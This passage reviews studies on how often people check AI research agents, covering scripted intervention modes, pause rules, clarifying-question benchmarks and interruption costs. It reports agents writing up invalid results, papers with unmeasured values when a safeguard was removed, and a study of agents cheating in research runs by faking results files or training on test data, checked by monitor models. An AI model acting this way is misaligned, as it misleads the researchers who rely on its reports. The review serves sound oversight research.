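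Among valid papers, CoPilot scores about two points higher than Step-by-Step. Its lead shrinks to 0.8 points if failed runs are included and each missing paper gets the lowest score, 1. The averages over ten topics are then 6.0 for CoPilot, 5.2 for Step-by-Step, 5.0 for Gate-Only and 3.4 for Full-Auto. How much a missing paper should count against a mode depends on what the researcher would have received instead. Getting no paper is better than getting a bad one that looks finished, because the researcher knows that something went wrong.

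### What early and late guidance repaired

Guidance before the experiment helped mostly by making the plan feasible. For the topic of ensembles (several models combined), the planned experiment had 240 combinations of settings, far too many for the time available. The guidance cut these to 60 and specified which statistical tests to use. But Pre-Experiment papers averaged 4.28, barely above the unattended ones, because a sound design didn't stop the agents from claiming more than their results supported.

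Guidance after the experiment addressed those claims by making the conclusions match the measurements and adding the study's limitations to the paper. The Post-Experiment condition yielded some of the best individual papers but only six valid ones, because editing can't supply results that the experiment never produced.

Early and late guidance seem to improve papers more together than the sum of their separate effects. Compared with Full-Auto, early guidance alone raised mean quality by 0.25 points and late guidance alone by 1.05, but CoPilot, which had both, raised it by 3.24. That would make sense if a paper needs both usable evidence and honest claims to pass. Gate-Only fits the same pattern. It had three interventions, like each half-mode, but spread them across both halves of the project, and it got five papers accepted where each half-mode got three.

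The failed runs also show how long an early fault can go unnoticed. Of the 13 runs that gave no valid paper, 11 stopped at stage 17, where the program won't draft a paper without usable measurements. The causes were earlier faults: a missing software package, a dataset that wouldn't load, or a design too large to finish. A person checking the experiment's first output, at stage 12, could have caught many of these. The stage 17 check does at least prevent the agents from writing up results they don't have.

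### Eight identical results

The run on the cross-validation topic continued despite a fault. Cross-validation estimates how well a model will do on new data by training it on part of the data, testing it on the rest, and repeating this with different splits. The question was which way of splitting works best when data is scarce.

The unattended run compared eight ways of splitting. All eight came out with exactly zero bias and zero variance, so the results couldn't be used to rank them. The agents wrote the paper anyway. To catch invented numbers, AutoResearchClaw checks every number in the draft against a record of what the experiment measured. The zeros passed this check because the experiment had produced them.

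A different automatic check flagged the conditions as identical and warned that the results had no variance, but it could not stop the run. The instructions for the coding stage also call for a short trial to check whether all conditions score the same, and for a harder test if they do. A person reading the warning would probably have stopped the run, but so would a rule that halts it whenever every condition gives the same result, and the rule needs no one's attention.

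In CoPilot mode, the agents received guidance to make sure that the splitting methods gave different results, that the slowest method fit within the time budget, and that the paper made no claims that weren't in the logs. In the guided run, they compared nine methods, found differences between them and described the findings as exploratory. The guided run scored 8.0, and the unattended run scored 4.0.

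### How far to trust the ranking

With ten topics and one run of each, luck can strongly affect the results. If CoPilot and Step-by-Step were equally good and the runs were independent, a gap at least as wide as seven accepted papers against five would still appear about 65% of the time. If CoPilot and Full-Auto were equally good, a gap at least as wide as theirs, seven against two, would appear about 7% of the time. The case for some guidance over none is therefore much stronger than the case for six interventions over 23.

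Some of the results are also odd given how the modes overlap. Every mode was supposed to receive the same guidance at the stages it covered, so Step-by-Step, which covered all of them, should have had everything CoPilot had at its six points, plus approvals elsewhere. Liu and colleagues argue that approving unimportant stages adds noise without adding information, but it is hard to see how a bare approval could lower a paper's score by two points. Post-Experiment and Full-Auto were the same program up to stage 13, yet four Post-Experiment runs failed to produce a valid paper, compared with two Full-Auto runs. Most of that difference is probably due to chance.

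CoPilot may also have had more help than the table shows. The table lists six interventions for CoPilot and 23 for Step-by-Step, but the text gives 19 and 29, and Liu and colleagues don't explain the difference. The larger figures might include the extra pauses, or stages that the program repeated after a failed experiment. If the larger figures are correct, Step-by-Step had about one and a half times as many interventions as CoPilot, rather than almost four times as many, and CoPilot's extra pauses may have brought guidance that Step-by-Step lacked.

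The biggest limitation is that no person supervised the agents. The program inserted scripted interventions, described as expert guidance, at the chosen stages. The agents were real, unlike those in the study by Zhou and colleagues described earlier, where people supervised simulated agents. Step-by-Step's poor results aren't evidence about fatigue, because a script doesn't get tired or bored by the nineteenth approval. They also aren't evidence against close steering, because Step-by-Step mostly just approved the work, while a person reading it at every stage can respond to what it contains.

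The timing of the experts' scripts also matters, but Liu and colleagues don't report who wrote them or when. The guidance on cross-validation is to check for the same fault that ruined the unattended run. A good statistician might have thought of that beforehand, but if the writer had already seen the failed run, the comparison measures the value of hindsight, which a researcher with a new project doesn't have. In the earlier model, such a script would catch a known error with a probability *q* close to 1. The gain from CoPilot would then be closer to an upper limit than to what a researcher should expect from six quick looks.

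The judge is another weak point. In the cross-validation example, the scores came from the program's own quality review at stage 20, which is also one of the six points where CoPilot received guidance. Guidance there could have influenced the grade as well as the paper. The judge could also miss serious faults. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues removed the safeguard against invented numbers, and the number of accepted papers rose from three to five. When they read the five, three contained values no experiment had measured.

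A broader comparison suggests that guidance improved the experiments much less than the papers. On 25 topics, including the ten above, two AI reviewers graded only the code, its execution and the analysis of results. CoPilot scored 0.648 out of 1, 9% higher than Full-Auto's 0.596, whereas mean paper quality had risen by 80%. About four-fifths of the 9% gain came from the analysis, while the execution score rose only from 0.562 to 0.578. The two scales aren't interchangeable, but it looks as though the scripts mainly helped the agents draw and present conclusions that their results could support.

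Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PaperClaw*, describe a program that also goes from a field of study to a finished paper and lets a person step in at any stage. Their AI judge rated papers as strong both with and without human help, but these ratings don't show how much the help contributed. Unlike AutoResearchClaw, PaperClaw writes down what would count as success before each experiment, forbids loosening that standard afterwards, and stops once the evidence is sufficient, which might matter for long unattended runs.

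### Three tries instead of a person

A researcher short of time could run the same project several times unattended and keep the best result, which uses more computing power but less of their time. Liu and colleagues tried this when testing AutoResearchClaw's components. They ran the complete system three times on each of the same ten topics, without guidance, and kept the highest-scoring paper for each. All ten topics now had a finished paper, mean quality was 5.62, and three papers were accepted.

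Extra tries were therefore good at making up for runs that failed to finish. If a run has a one-in-five chance of failing for some temporary reason, all three tries will fail less than 1% of the time. Extra tries did less for the quality of the research. Mean quality was higher than with approval at every stage, but two fewer papers were accepted, and CoPilot did much better on both measures with only one try per topic.

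This may be because an agent that can't do a topic tends to fail at it every time. For example, an agent that doesn't know the March labels are reversed will use them on all three tries. If each try had an independent 20% chance of acceptance, three tries would succeed at least once on 49% of topics, or about five out of ten, but the actual number was three. With so few topics, the difference could easily be luck, but it fits the pattern in METR's data, where repeated attempts at a task mostly all succeed or all fail.

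The comparison isn't strict, and Liu and colleagues warn against reading the two sets of results side by side. CoPilot had one try, so a fair test would have given it three as well. The first set of results averages over valid papers only, while the second covers every topic on which any of the three tries finished. Taking the highest of three scores also favours papers that the judge happened to overrate. A researcher who doesn't trust the judge to pick the best paper must read three per topic, which uses up the attention the method was meant to save.

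The gap between one try and the best of three gives a rough idea of how much luck affects a single run. If scores on a topic follow a bell curve, the best of three will on average be 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, so the rise from 4.03 to 5.62 implies a standard deviation of about 1.9 points between runs of the same topic. On topics where both modes gave a valid paper, CoPilot beat Full-Auto by 3.21 points and Step-by-Step by 2.16. There were at most eight such topics, so the first lead is at most about 3.4 times the difference chance would typically produce, and the second at most about 2.3 times. Again, some guidance looks better than none, but it is uncertain whether less guidance is better than more, especially since this is one of many possible comparisons between seven modes.

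Extra unattended runs cost less than regular checks. Each run costs between $3 and $15 in model use, so two more cost $6 to $30. Six five-minute checks, at the $8 each assumed earlier, cost $48, and 19 would cost $152. On topics this small, a researcher who can quickly recognise a good paper might reasonably start with three unattended runs and step in only if all three fail. The comparison changes when each run occupies a cluster for a day, because extra runs then cost more.

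A system can also use computing power for criticism. When Liu and colleagues removed the debates between agents, mean quality in the three-try test fell from 5.62 to 4.25. Without the ability to repair failed experiments, the system finished only six topics out of ten, even with three tries each. Full-Auto had both features in the main experiment, and human guidance still improved on it. So AI critics replaced some, but not all, of the help a person could give.

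An AI model can also check the record of a run for problems. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, tested this on 169 records of research runs in which the agent cheated, for example by writing a false results file or training on the test data. In 41 of them the agent cheated on its own, and in the other 128 the researchers had a model insert the cheating. A typical record held 264 commands, only one of them offending. The best of eight models, Claude Opus 5, found 73% of the offending commands on average, and about 70% of the commands it flagged were truly offending. Such a model could do a useful first check of an overnight run, but a person would still need to look for the cheating it missed. Because every record in the test contained cheating, the results also don't show how often it would wrongly flag honest runs.

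### Direction before the run and in the middle of it

Li and colleagues, mainly at Meta's research laboratory FAIR, also varied how much a person directed their agent. The agent had to build a benchmark, a set of test tasks for AI models. A good benchmark has to be hard without being broken, and no ready-made score measures both, so the job is closer to open-ended research than most of what agents do in experiments.

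The agent, a language model called Muse Spark 1.1, produced ten tasks in each of ten rounds. Its own reference solution had to score at least 0.9 on a task before any solver saw it. Other models and a second copy of Muse Spark then tried to solve the tasks. AI judges looked for faults such as leaked answers or impossible requirements, and only a version that passed all five of their tests could be the basis for the next round. The final choice was the valid version on which Muse Spark did worst.

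Li and colleagues gave the agent no direction, a single sentence saying what to build, or a detailed specification with a hand-picked set of sources, and in each case it then ran unattended. In one of the benchmarks, solvers judge whether an author's reply to a reviewer really answers the criticism. The scores below are from four solvers on the chosen version, and lower scores mean a harder benchmark. Nemotron and Claude Opus 5 took no part in the agent's revisions, so the agent couldn't have tailored the tasks to their weaknesses.

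| Human direction before the run | Muse Spark 1.1 | Muse Glimmer | Nemotron | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (agent chose its own subject) | 90 | 84 | 80 | 98.0 |
| One sentence | 84.4 | 83.7 | 81 | 83.1 |
| Detailed specification and sources | 43.5 | 51.2 | 39.1 | 65.9 |

The one-sentence version made little difference to three of the four solvers, while the detailed specification roughly halved their scores (lower is better). On a second benchmark, about spotting research ideas that have already failed, the detailed version again helped more, though Claude Opus 5 improved less, from 90.7 to 84.4.

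The row without direction is a weak baseline because it comes from a single run in which the agent chose its own subject. Comparing a one-sentence instruction with a detailed specification is fairer, since both fix the subject. But the specification came with curated sources, and the experiment doesn't separate their effect from that of the instructions. It also leaves out the time a person spent preparing the instructions and sources, which is a form of attention even if nobody checks on the agent afterwards.

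Still, this is good evidence that the instructions can matter as much as the checks. If a researcher gives an agent a one-sentence instruction and gets a poor result, she may need to write better instructions rather than check more often. In the AutoResearchClaw experiment, too, a researcher who had foreseen the problem could have put the most useful kind of early guidance, such as the cut from 240 combinations to 60, in the original instructions.

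A third benchmark tested direction during a run and has the cleanest design in this section. Its tasks involved finding bugs that make a model train badly without causing an error message. The agent worked alone for five rounds from a detailed specification and seemed to get stuck, with Muse Spark still scoring above 92. Li and colleagues then split the run into two copies. One continued alone, while the other received three instructions from a person: give the solver a job lasting several hours, build each task from complete source files instead of excerpts, and grade a repair by testing how the program behaves.

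| Solver | Continued alone | Continued with guidance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 88.1 | 64.2 | 23.9 |
| Muse Glimmer | 85.6 | 54.2 | 31.4 |
| Nemotron | 83.8 | 48.8 | 35.0 |

Because both copies had the same history, the agent's luck in the first five rounds can't explain the gap. The split also compares computing power with human attention more directly than the three-try test did. Over the same number of remaining rounds, the copy left alone brought Muse Spark's score down from above 92 to 88.1, while the copy given three instructions brought it down to 64.2.

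The person stepped in when help was likely to make a difference. The scores had stopped moving, a visible sign that the agent had run out of useful ideas. *Barbarians at the Gate* found the same in its code searches. A check triggered by a lack of progress would have caught this stall without anyone watching the first five rounds, but it would have missed the product-review agent at three in the morning because that agent's scores were steadily improving.

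One split of one run can't show how large the benefit usually is, and the two copies could have diverged by chance after the split. The same model, Muse Spark 1.1, also built the tasks, tried to solve them, marked the answers and judged their quality. Nemotron's results make it unlikely that the tasks were hard only for Muse Spark, but a low score from another solver doesn't show that the tasks were worth solving. Li and colleagues expect the need for direction to change as models improve.

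### The same hours with a better model

None of these experiments measured how much time a person spent guiding the agents. The scripts in AutoResearchClaw required no human attention, and Li and colleagues measured the quality of the benchmarks but not the hours spent directing the work. The experiments can show that guidance helps, but not whether it is worth the time it takes.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot published on 30 November 2026, does count human time. Every participant had eight hours of active human time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. (Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a narrower set of data.) METR's researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 active hours to reach the level that the Opus 4.6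 group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

The pilot varied the AI model and held the person's time budget fixed, so it tests something different from the AutoResearchClaw experiment. It shows that a person can get more done in an hour with a better agent. This might be because the agent needs fewer corrections, gets more done in each turn, or suggests better ideas. Only the need for fewer corrections is directly a reason to check less often. If the agent only gets more done per turn, more work may be at stake between checks, and the best interval under the earlier model of checking would then be shorter.

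The task also suited an unattended agent, because the agent can measure a script's running time itself after every change. The speed-up might be quite different in research where the main difficulty is deciding what a result means.

Counting active human time avoids a problem in METR's earlier work. In 2025, METR found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower, and it began a second study that August. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) give three reasons for distrusting the new data in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. More developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably made the measured benefit too small. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour also changed who took part. When developers ran several agents at once, the records of how long each task took became unreliable.

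That last problem affects any study of how often to check. Suppose a researcher starts an agent at ten, works on something else, looks in for five minutes at noon and collects the result at two. The project took four hours by the clock but perhaps fifteen minutes of her attention, including the time to write the instructions. By the clock, close steering might look faster, even if it took her whole morning. A study has to record the time she spends, the time she waits and the quality of the result.

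METR's design could be adapted to vary how often people check on an agent. Everyone would use the same model on the same task, and the experimenters would randomly assign how often each person may look at the agent's work, say every ten minutes, every two hours or only at the end. The participants would have to be real researchers who don't know in advance where the agent will go wrong. The experiment would also need a task without an automatic score, and graders who don't know which schedule produced which result.

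## Agents that decide when to stop and ask

In the bug-finding experiment, a person watching the scores saw that they had stopped changing and stepped in. Alternatively, the agent can work alone until it, or the program that runs it, judges that it needs a person, and then stop and ask. This gives the researcher much of the benefit of close steering for far less attention if the judgement is good, but if it is poor, the run is effectively unattended while she believes it is supervised.

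### A threshold that learns from overrides

Liu and colleagues describe a mechanism of this kind in AutoResearchClaw, called SmartPause. The program estimates its uncertainty at each stage and, if the estimate exceeds a threshold, stops and shows the researcher the decision. The threshold adapts to her past answers, so the program pauses more often at stages where she frequently overrides it and continues without pausing at those where she nearly always approves.

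Suppose uncertainty runs from 0 to 1 and every stage starts with a threshold of 0.5. Over ten projects, the researcher changes the experiment design six times and never changes the literature search. The threshold might then fall to 0.3 for the design and rise to 0.8 for the search. If the program's uncertainty is 0.4 at both stages of the next project, it will ask about the design but do the search without asking.

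This needs no setup, but the threshold can rise too high. If a busy researcher approves things without reading them, the program learns to stop asking. Once a stage no longer pauses, it produces no more approvals or overrides, so nothing lowers the threshold again if the next project is harder. Occasional random pauses would help with that.

Liu and colleagues tested SmartPause only as part of CoPilot mode and with scripted input, so the threshold could not adapt to a real person's habits. CoPilot's good results therefore don't show that SmartPause works.

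### A list of reasons to pause

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the AI Scientist*, use a list of reasons instead of a number. Their system, Deep Research, investigates biology questions in cycles that take minutes. In each cycle it plans tasks, searches the literature and analyses data, updates its hypothesis and proposes what to do next. A gatekeeper agent then decides whether to start another cycle or wait for the researcher. It pauses when:

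- findings contradict each other on a point that affects the main hypothesis;
- the question has more than one reading, or the work may be heading away from what the user wants;
- the possible next steps are incompatible;
- the same evidence supports competing conclusions;
- the hypothesis is well supported and more work would change little;
- the system has already answered the question well enough;
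- the next step is a heavy analysis that the user didn't request, such as training a model.

By default, there is also a limit of five cycles. At a pause, the researcher can approve the plan, drop tasks, add data or change the objective.

Each pause comes with a reason, so the researcher knows what she has to decide. Some of the reasons are stopping rules. For example, a gatekeeper might have ended the overnight product-review run after its twenty planned jobs, but it would probably have missed the wrong step count, which looked like an ordinary setting and didn't contradict anything.

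How well the gatekeeper picks its moments is unknown. Weidener and colleagues benchmarked only the agent that analyses data.

### Fixed gates, chosen levels and timeouts

*NORA* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent for spatial data science, which works with maps, satellite images and other location data. The agent has nine checkpoints, all chosen in advance. Six belong to the normal course of a project: the opening interview, the choice of idea, each round of review, the report that precedes the paper, certain figures and the final submission. The other three depend on events. The agent must ask before it uses an access key or downloads a very large file, before it replaces real data with synthetic data, and when it gets stuck.

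These three don't depend on the agent's own uncertainty, because an event triggers each one. The rule on synthetic data guards against the kind of made-up data Goodfire saw. In a NORA case study on crime in Atlanta, the official data source failed, the agent reported the gap, and the researcher supplied the file.

A gate still catches only what somebody thinks to check. In another case study, NORA measured the height of ground floors from street-view photographs. It took its list of buildings from OpenStreetMap, a volunteer-made map that was missing many of the town's buildings, and the gaps distorted every later statistic. The researcher intervened about a dozen times, often to correct or inform the agent, for instance by pointing it to the right code or telling it not to retrain a model. So even with nine checkpoints, much of the useful help came from a person following the work.

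SAGA, the system presented in *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2025), lets researchers choose how involved to be. It designs molecules and materials in rounds. In each round it proposes objectives, searches for candidates that score well on them, analyses the results and revises the objectives. In co-pilot mode scientists help with both the analysis and the new objectives, in semi-pilot mode they comment only on the analysis, and in autopilot mode they do neither. Autopilot did about as well as the guided modes on superhard materials and on most measures for DNA sequences. But a program can score every candidate in these tasks, so the result may not carry over to research that can't be scored automatically.

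Arbor, another research agent, runs without pauses by default. Its documentation, *Interaction Modes (Human-in-the-Loop)*, describes two gates that a researcher can switch on separately or together. One pauses the run for her to choose where to explore next, and the other pauses it for her to approve or edit each idea before it runs. She can also type a command at any time to send guidance, pause the run or stop it. A read-only companion answers questions about the run, which should make quick checks easier.

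The designs differ most when the researcher is asleep.

| Design | When it stops for a person | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| SmartPause | Uncertainty exceeds the learned threshold | Waits |
| Deep Research's gatekeeper | One of seven reasons applies | Waits; a separate autonomous mode never asks and runs for up to 20 cycles |
| NORA | Nine checkpoints | Waits, with its progress saved so that it can resume |
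| SAGA | Every round in co-pilot and semi-pilot modes | Waits; autopilot never asks |
| Arbor | At whichever gates are on | Waits, or continues after a timeout if the researcher has chosen that |

If an agent has a question at three in the morning and the researcher is back at seven, waiting loses four hours. Continuing on the agent's best guess loses that time only if the guess is wrong. If a wrong guess wastes only time on a machine that would otherwise sit idle, continuing is never worse than waiting, and Arbor's timeout makes sense. But approval gates for actions that can't be undone, such as deleting data, spending money or submitting a paper, should have no timeout, because silence shouldn't count as approval for them.

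### A pause rule with numbers

When the researcher is around, the agent can follow Horvitz's rule and ask if the expected loss from guessing is greater than the loss from asking. Say the product-review agent notices in the afternoon that the March labels look odd and has to decide whether to keep them. It estimates a 20% chance of guessing wrong, which would spoil all twenty training jobs, or 400 minutes of work. Asking takes five minutes of the researcher's time, and the GPU usually sits idle for half an hour until she replies. If a minute of her time counts the same as a minute of GPU time, asking loses 35 minutes. Guessing loses 80 minutes on average, so the agent should ask.

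The agent should ask whenever the chance of guessing wrong is above about 9%. If it has other useful jobs to run while it waits, asking uses up only five minutes, and the break-even point falls to just over 1%. Many more questions are therefore worth asking when an agent can post a question and carry on with work that doesn't depend on the answer.

The weakness is that the agent estimates this chance itself. If the real chance of error is 20% but the agent estimates 2%, it calculates an expected loss of only eight minutes from guessing and doesn't stop to ask.

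### What happens when agents can ask

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents ask when they should. They started with 500 real software problems that human annotators had judged clear enough to solve, and had GPT-4o shorten each to a vague summary. A coding agent received the full text, the summary alone, or the summary plus a simulated user it could question. The simulated user was another copy of GPT-4o, which was given the full text and told which files needed changing. If it didn't have an answer, it said so.

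When the instructions required the models to ask questions, all six solved significantly more of the vague problems, with gains of up to 74% over working from the summary alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full text, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54% of its own.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues then made questions optional and randomly gave each agent either a full problem or a vague one. In a neutral prompt, they told the agent it could ask if anything was unclear, and in a strong prompt, they told it that asking was critical to success.

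| Model | Vague tasks with no question, neutral prompt | Clear tasks with a question, neutral prompt | Vague tasks with no question, strong prompt | Clear tasks with a question, strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |

Only Claude Sonnet 4 got better at telling the summarized tasks from the originals without also asking more needless questions. Sonnet 3.5 and Llama mostly just asked more questions, and Qwen never asked any. The summaries were much vaguer than the originals, so this should have been an easy test. The better questioners saved the person time by reading the code first and asking only for what they couldn't find there.

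These models are old now, but newer ones still guess. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, hid three to five gaps in each of 300 software and database tasks. A gap might be a missing value, an ambiguous term or two conflicting requirements. For example, one task includes the phrase "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Most gaps become apparent only once the agent is working, and it can then ask a simulated person a question. The table counts a task as solved if any of three tries succeeded.

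| Model | Database tasks solved, full information | Database tasks solved, agent must ask | Share of gaps it asked about | Software tasks solved, full information | Software tasks solved, agent must ask | Share of gaps it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |

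Success falls partly because an agent must resolve every gap to pass. An agent with a 61% chance of asking about each of four independent gaps will ask about all four only 14% of the time. The share of gaps found is a more useful measure, but it is also low.

When Claude Opus 4.6 had to ask its questions without looking at the data, using only the database task descriptions, it found 11% of the gaps instead of 61%. A round of questions before any work starts would miss most gaps of this kind. Trinh and colleagues chose gaps that would surface late, though, and in real projects more of them may be visible at the start. One reason to ask early anyway is that most real coding sessions open with a brief, incomplete or vague instruction (*SWE-INTERACT*, 2026).

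*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 100 tasks built from real jobs on the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The agent inspects the files, questions a simulated client for as long as it likes, and then builds the software with no further help. GPT-6 Astra passed 67% of the tasks, Claude Opus 5 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 60%. In a separate test of what they had understood, the three scored between 84% and 88%. In the original conversations between clients and freelancers, about 69% of the requirements that emerged after the first request came up in the first quarter of the exchange. Together with the HiL-Bench result, this suggests that an agent should ask one round of questions after looking at the data and before starting any long job, and should still be able to ask later.

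Agents sometimes fail to stop even when they are plainly stuck. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models software repairs with faults in the working environment, such as a folder the agent had no permission to change. When only outside help could fix the fault, the agents nearly always saw enough evidence of that, typically within the first ten steps, but 34% of the runs still continued until their 80 steps ran out. Some agents evidently kept going because nobody had given them a proper way to stop. Adding a tool for handing the problem to a person, with instructions that made stopping acceptable, cut the share to 6.7%.

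The tool made almost no difference to one model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, which rarely used it. Handing work over well is a separate skill. In over a third of their reports, the agents described only part of what they had done and checked, so the person taking over would have to reconstruct the rest.

### The agent that is confident and wrong

The main objection to letting agents decide when to ask is that they may not detect their own misunderstandings. Misreading a task often produces no error message, unlike an obstacle such as a locked folder, so an agent may continue without asking when a check would help most.

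The failures in HiL-Bench support this for some models. On the database tasks, 76–88% of the reasoning failures by OpenAI's models came from applying a wrong belief, and the pattern barely changed when the models had someone to ask. By contrast, in 45% of its failures to stay aligned with the task, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. A better way to ask might help in cases like these, but not when an agent has no doubts about its wrong belief.

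*ProSoftArena* (2026) directly compares interventions started by an expert with those requested by the agent. Agents worked in a code editor alone, with an expert who watched and could take over, or with an expert who helped only on request. On the harder tasks, GPT-5 succeeded 27% of the time alone, 73% with the watching expert, and 33% when it had to ask. It asked for help about once every three tasks, while the watching expert stepped in about three times per task.

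The percentages are consistent with a set of only 15 tasks, so the gain from asking may be a single task. The comparison also understates the watching expert's time, because the recorded 48 seconds per task covers only the takeovers, not the watching. Still, the same kind of help was available in both cases, and the agent mostly didn't ask for it.

Decisions like the one about the March labels, where a question takes 35 minutes and a wrong guess loses 400, show how good an agent's judgement must be before it can replace a gate. If the agent would guess wrong in 20 of 100 such decisions, never asking would lose 133 hours. Asking 20 questions, 8 of them about wrong guesses, would reduce the total loss to 92 hours. A gate at every decision would take 58 hours, provided the researcher always spots the fault. To beat the gates with 20 questions, the agent would have to catch more than 13 of the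 20 wrong guesses, or more than 65%, whereas the best share in HiL-Bench was 61%.

That comparison depends heavily on how much time a wrong guess wastes. If it were only 100 minutes, gating every decision would waste more time than never asking. Gates suit the few decisions that a lot of later work depends on, and the agent can decide the rest itself.

### Backstops for a silent agent

Of the usual remedies, fixed gates have the best evidence, though most of it comes from AutoResearchClaw's small scripted experiment, in which runs with three gates did better than runs with none. But stopping the agent doesn't help if the person reviewing its work doesn't ask where the data came from, as NORA's incomplete building list shows.

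A second model can review the work without taking up anyone's time. In NORA, agents never grade their own output. A separate reviewer scores it, and if the score stays too low, the later stages don't start unless a person overrules the reviewer. In AutoResearchClaw, removing the debates between agents cut the number of accepted papers from three to one. This suggests that AI critics are useful, but they can score work too highly. When six experts and three language models graded NORA's reports, the models gave an average of 7.7 out of 10 and the experts 6.0. The gap was widest on rigour, with about 8.2 from the models and 5.2 from the experts. The experts also disagreed considerably among themselves, giving one report scores from 3.9 to 8.1.

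A reviewer that sees only the written instructions also misses some of the same problems the agent does. It could notice the unequal step counts in the product-review project, but not the reversed March labels.

The agent can also review its own work on a schedule. SAGA does this every round, and Du and colleagues compared it with a version that kept its original objectives. In the search for antibiotics, the version with fixed objectives found molecules with high predicted activity that would have made poor drugs. SAGA on autopilot detected the problem and added objectives for stability in the body and resemblance to known drugs, which improved the candidates. It corrected a drift from the intended goal without human help, though a program could measure the main parts of that goal.

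A review also has to be able to change what happens next, which AutoResearchClaw's warning about the eight identical results could not do. Chen and colleagues got better results from a simple program that checked for signs that the agent was stuck and then prompted it to review its remaining work. With Qwen3-Coder-30B, the model that ignored the help tool, the success rate after the fault had been cleared rose from 7.6% to 21.8%.

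Training may eventually reduce the need for such backstops. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, for questions that addressed a real gap and penalised it for irrelevant ones. The trained model asked better questions and solved more tasks that it hadn't seen before, and training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks. *Asking What Matters* (2026) first measures which kinds of missing information do the most harm, then trains a model to ask about those. Usage records can help show how often an agent such as Claude Code stops to ask in everyday use.

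## What a check costs the person and how much it catches

In the model of checking intervals, a check takes five minutes, and in the model's simplest version the researcher always spots the error. Studies of people at work suggest that a check often takes longer than that and catches far fewer errors.

### Getting back to interrupted work

A researcher who stops other work to check on an agent has to find her place again afterwards. Psychologists measure the *resumption lag*, the time between finishing the interruption and taking the next step in the original task. *Examining the cognitive processes underlying resumption costs in task-interruption contexts* summarizes experiments in which people took longer over interrupted tasks, made more errors and often forgot to go back to them.

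In the laboratory study *Opportune moments for task interruptions*, people took about half a second to resume a simple task. The delay depended on where in the task the interruption fell, but not on how long it lasted. Real work is harder to resume. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research in which software developers needed 10 to 15 minutes to recover when fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes for architecture or security work. A researcher who keeps checking her agent is interrupting herself, and the same paper cites a study of 17 developers in which self-interruptions could be more disruptive than interruptions from outside.

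Some of the cost doesn't show up in working hours. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) found that people finished interrupted tasks faster than uninterrupted ones, and just as well, but with more stress, frustration, time pressure and effort. They think people make up for interruptions by working faster.

If a five-minute check takes another fifteen minutes to recover from, *c* is twenty minutes, and the best interval for an agent with a 27-hour horizon doubles from 2.5 hours of human-pace work to about five. At ten times human speed, the agent does five hours of work in half an hour. The researcher would spend twenty minutes of each half hour checking and recovering, so she might as well watch the whole run. The recovery time only matters if she was concentrating on something else, so a check between two other jobs takes much less of her time.

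In the older experiments, an interrupted task normally stayed as the person left it, but *Omo* (2026) points out that an agent's work keeps changing while the person is away. When she returns, she has to remember what she wanted and also find out what has changed.

### Waits of a few minutes

Someone who steers closely avoids most of this but has to wait for the agent between turns. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who use agents daily. The interviewees found the waits hard to predict; one said a task might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour". Ten often watched the agent work. Watching sometimes helped, as when one saw an agent looking in the wrong folder, but mostly they couldn't follow the log and felt they were wasting time. Eleven had switched to other work during a wait, and seven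 had turned to their phones or social media.

A wait of a few minutes can be worse than a much shorter or much longer one. After a few seconds, the researcher still has the problem in mind. In three hours, she can do other work, even if she needs fifteen minutes to get into it. A four-minute wait ends before she has got into anything else, and she still has to find her way back to the agent's task. She can't fully leave that task during the wait, because the agent may finish, stall or ask a question at any moment. Pu and colleagues call this divided monitoring.

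They then had 16 people make short videos or small web tools with an agent. A typical wait for the agent was about 75 seconds. People left the agent's browser tab in 26 of 56 waits and spent 35% of the waiting time in other tabs. Their median rating of how fragmented their attention felt was 6 on a seven-point scale. Sidecar is a chat panel next to the agent that answers questions about the run and lists choices the user never specified. With it, people left the tab in 7 of 63 waits and the fragmentation rating fell to 3, but their rating of mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5.

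This experiment didn't compare waits of different lengths, so the case against waits of several minutes rests on the interviews and on reasoning about recovery time. Some people also adapt to waiting. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) quotes one developer who works on two or three problems while waiting for AI, and another who goes to meetings and reviews the results afterwards. This may have a drawback that people don't notice. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), developers who used AI tools switched back to their coding window more and more often over the months, while those who didn't use AI did so less. Yet in a survey, about as many people thought their switching had decreased as thought it had increased.

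This is a reason for a researcher to avoid turns that last a few minutes. She can keep turns very short, as in a live notebook, or give the agent several steps at once so that she can step away completely.

### Reviewing work that looks right

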